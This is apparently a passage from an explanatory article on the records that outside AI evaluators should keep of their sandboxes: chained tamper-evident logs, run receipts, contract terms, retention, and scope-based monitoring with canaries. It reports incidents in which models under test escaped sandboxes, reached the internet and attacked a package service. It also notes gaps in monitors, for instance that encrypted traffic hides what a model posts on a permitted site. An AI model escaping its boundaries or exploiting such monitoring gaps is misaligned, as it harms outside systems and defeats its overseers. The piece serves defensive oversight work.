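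In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga makes a related argument about agents. He points out that the system an agent acts on creates its own log, which the agent doesn't write, and he would treat the agent's account of itself as a claim. He has a commercial reason to stress the problem because his company works in this area, but the argument is sound. In the example, the package mirror's request log could confirm or contradict the model's transcript.

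Someone could also edit a log later. The evaluator can make this detectable by chaining the entries' fingerprints, as a machine does in remote attestation, so that changing an old entry alters every later fingerprint. Every hour, the evaluator sends the developer the latest fingerprint, which reveals nothing about the entries' content. If the evaluator then rewrites an earlier entry, the fingerprints will no longer match. Chaining doesn't prevent someone from recording a false entry originally, so the cloud provider's separate log of connections is valuable.

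Nobody has to read all of this, because a program can compare the 1,000 sets of settings with the four templates and list the differences. An auditor would then examine each difference, each exception and a sample of the alerts that staff dismissed. The auditor would also read the four templates' escape tests, which take more judgement to assess.

### Finding out later which runs were affected

An opinion column in SC Media proposes that each run leave a dated "receipt", so that an evaluator that discovers a wrongly configured harness three months after delivering its results could tell a client whether the client's runs were affected. The receipt would record the version of the environment, the network policy in force, the targets, the model and its safeguards, whether other clients shared the infrastructure, and an identifier for the evidence that the evaluator kept.

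The column also proposes two contract terms. Incident clauses usually require the evaluator to notify a client if something went wrong in that client's own engagement. The first term would extend this duty to any material defect in a configuration, harness or shared service that the client's runs had used, even if the evaluator found it while testing for someone else. The second would let a client ask the evaluator to check whether any of the client's past runs used a faulty configuration and report the result.

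The example file shows how this might work. Three months after the evaluation, an engineer discovers that a faulty gateway update 20 hours into the test let sandboxes from the fourth template reach the internet. The settings records show that 170 of that template's 250 runs were active after the update, and the egress log shows that four of those connected to an outside address. The evaluator gives the developer the 170 run numbers, reads the transcripts of those four first and contacts the owners of the systems the model reached.

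Without the settings records, the evaluator might have to read all 1,000 transcripts. It would probably find the four runs, but it couldn't identify the other 166 from their transcripts. A conventional incident clause might not require it to mention those 166.

NIST, NSA and CISA define a "near-miss" as an event that did not become a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. A run in which an agent with hacking skills had an unplanned internet connection would probably qualify. Counting near-misses would also provide the number of runs with an open connection, which is missing from Irregular's and Anthropic's accounts.

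According to SC Media, Irregular has since described further work on documenting setups, sharing forensic evidence and revalidating its environments. It also promised a white paper. To help a client in this position, the paper would need to list the affected configurations and dates, with the number of runs for each.

The right to check past runs is of little use if the logs have been deleted. The TechRadar column reports that an Anthropic model's false tip to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days, and that Google took about four months to confirm Gemini's May breach. The earliest known incident at Irregular went unnoticed for about six months. An evaluator that deleted its logs after 90 days would still have had them for only the first of these cases. Keeping logs for at least a year seems sensible.

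Long retention conflicts with other duties. Green advises companies to reconcile the American practices with their privacy and data-minimisation obligations before an incident occurs. Full transcripts may contain test questions and details of an unreleased model, which both developers and evaluators want to store in as few places as possible. An evaluator could keep the settings, network checks and connection logs for longer than the transcripts, because they reveal much less. After deleting the transcripts, it could still identify the affected runs but might not be able to reconstruct what the model did.

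According to ExecutiveGov, participants at NIST's workshop wanted stronger contract terms on incident notification and vendors' responsibilities, and the report stresses detailed records of models, infrastructure and third-party dependencies.

### Short deadlines and crowded alert logs

Even an evaluator with only two or three days for a round of tests, like Irregular, should have time to collect the automated records. If a network check takes 30 seconds, 1,000 checks take just over eight hours of machine time, but the sandboxes can perform them in parallel, so each run starts only 30 seconds later.

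The engineering work is a larger burden, especially for small evaluators. One team could reduce it by building the recording tools for everyone in a shared framework such as Inspect.

The supervised escape attempt is harder to schedule. Anthropic would ideally like partners to do this testing "at length" before they begin evaluating, but an evaluator can't start the testing until it has the model. Ten hours of escape attempts would take up a sixth of the 60 hours in the example. An older model could attack the templates in advance, leaving a shorter session for the new one, but the older model's results would be weaker evidence.

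Developers largely control this deadline, since they decide when to hand over the model and when to release it. Anthropic paused all external cyber evaluations of its pre-release models after the July incidents, so it can evidently accept a delay when it thinks the reason is good enough. The deadline is therefore at least as good a reason to give evaluators earlier access as it is to require less evidence.

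Irregular raised a different problem, that a model in a hacking test is supposed to behave suspiciously. If each of the 1,000 runs contains 300 commands, the monitor must check 300,000 commands. A detector that flags a third of them as attacks produces 100,000 alerts, or nearly 1,700 an hour, which is more than anyone can review.

Monitoring is easier when the monitor is given the scope of the exercise, because it only has to check whether a command's target is permitted, not whether the command is an attack. If it flags one command in 10,000, staff receive 30 alerts over the whole evaluation, or one every two hours. These numbers are invented, but the gap between the two kinds of monitor would be large under most reasonable assumptions.

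Monitoring whether the models stayed in scope wouldn't necessarily have caught the attack on OpenAI's package service, because they had permission to contact it. The evaluator should also monitor the service itself. A package mirror doesn't need to run unfamiliar programs or scan the network, so ordinary intrusion detection can work well there even while models are carrying out legitimate attacks inside the sandbox. The American agencies also suggest "canaries" to detect agents that have left their boundaries. A canary might be a fake password or an unused machine placed outside the sandbox. Nobody has a legitimate reason to access it, so a single alert is worth investigating.

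The file should record who dismissed each alert and why, because reviewers can dismiss correct alerts. Anthropic found that its automated monitors had correctly flagged flawed training environments, but reviewers had sometimes dismissed the flags as false positives, so the environments stayed in training longer than they should have. This happened in training, but tired staff at the end of a 60-hour evaluation could easily make the same mistake.

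False alerts could also tempt an evaluator to weaken its monitor. Anthropic's internal classifier blocks a suspected escape attempt before the command runs, ends the task and alerts a human. If the model was doing nothing wrong, the evaluator has lost a legitimate run and may underestimate what the model can do. The evaluator might then raise the alert threshold halfway through the test, so the file should list any change to the threshold as an exception that someone has to approve.

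### Tests that need internet access

Some tests need internet access to be realistic, because a model may appear less dangerous than it is if it can't download tools as a human attacker would. Anthropic allows such tests with pre-release models, but works with evaluators to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that leaves its declared scope.

An evaluator can often avoid giving the model live internet access by copying what the test requires. For example, it might put a set of hacking tools on a local mirror before the run starts. The mirror replaces an open route to the internet, but it is still a connected service that the evaluator has to secure. The evaluator also has to guess which tools the model will use, and the model's choice of tools may be part of what the test is meant to measure.

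If the model needs to reach real websites, the evaluator can list them, with the purpose and expiry time of each permission, and send all the traffic through a monitored gateway. The file can then show that the model reached only those sites, but it may not show what the model did there. Most web traffic is encrypted, so unless the gateway decrypts it, the log contains little more than the destination and the amount of data. A model could post a message to a stranger on a permitted site, and the log entry might look much like the entry for a download.

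If the model under test has unrestricted internet access, the configuration record is of little use because no address is forbidden. The evaluator has to show that its monitor would detect harmful behaviour and stop it in time. It could test the monitor in a simulated copy of the internet, using a model instructed to misbehave, and record how long the monitor takes to end each run. In AISI's incident, the alert came days late, although staff reacted quickly once they received it.

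### Whether any law requires this evidence

As of mid-November 2026, the American, British and Australian authorities do not appear to have imposed a binding duty specific to outside evaluators' sandboxes. Laws on hacking and negligence apply to evaluators as they do to other companies, but they mostly take effect after someone has been harmed and don't require an evidence file.

Illinois's SB 315, which requires audits of large developers from 2028, comes closest to a legal duty to audit evaluators' sandboxes. The duty falls on the developer, so an auditor would probably examine an outside evaluator's sandbox only if the audit covered tests the developer had commissioned from others. The auditor could then ask the developer for the evaluator's run records, which is another reason for developers to secure a contractual right to those records now.

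Australia may go further. On 10 November, its government announced plans to legislate protections for frontier AI companies operating there, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). A new regulator would enforce them with significant penalties. Companies would have to maintain security controls throughout development and deployment, allow independent evaluation of their models and report incidents rapidly. The government has not published a draft law or starting date.

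A duty to allow independent evaluation would probably lead to more outside tests without setting any standard for their sandboxes. The duty to maintain security controls might cover those sandboxes if the eventual law treats a test on an evaluator's machines as part of the developer's own development process.

The UK's AISI has said it isn't seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) expresses hope that best practice could later inform formal technical standards. MeriTalk reports that NIST plans to examine how logging should change for AI incidents, which could lead to new material on forensic evidence in NIST's log-management guide.

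Voluntary guidance can gain legal weight without a new law. Green expects the American practices to become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably, and thinks the new definitions will shape contracts, insurance questionnaires and document requests in lawsuits. If a model attacked a company from an evaluator's sandbox, the company's lawyers could ask why the evaluator had no tamper-resistant logs when three federal agencies had recommended them.

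Without waiting for a court or legislature, developers can refuse to supply a model until the evaluator agrees in writing to keep the records, hand them over on request and report any defect it finds later.
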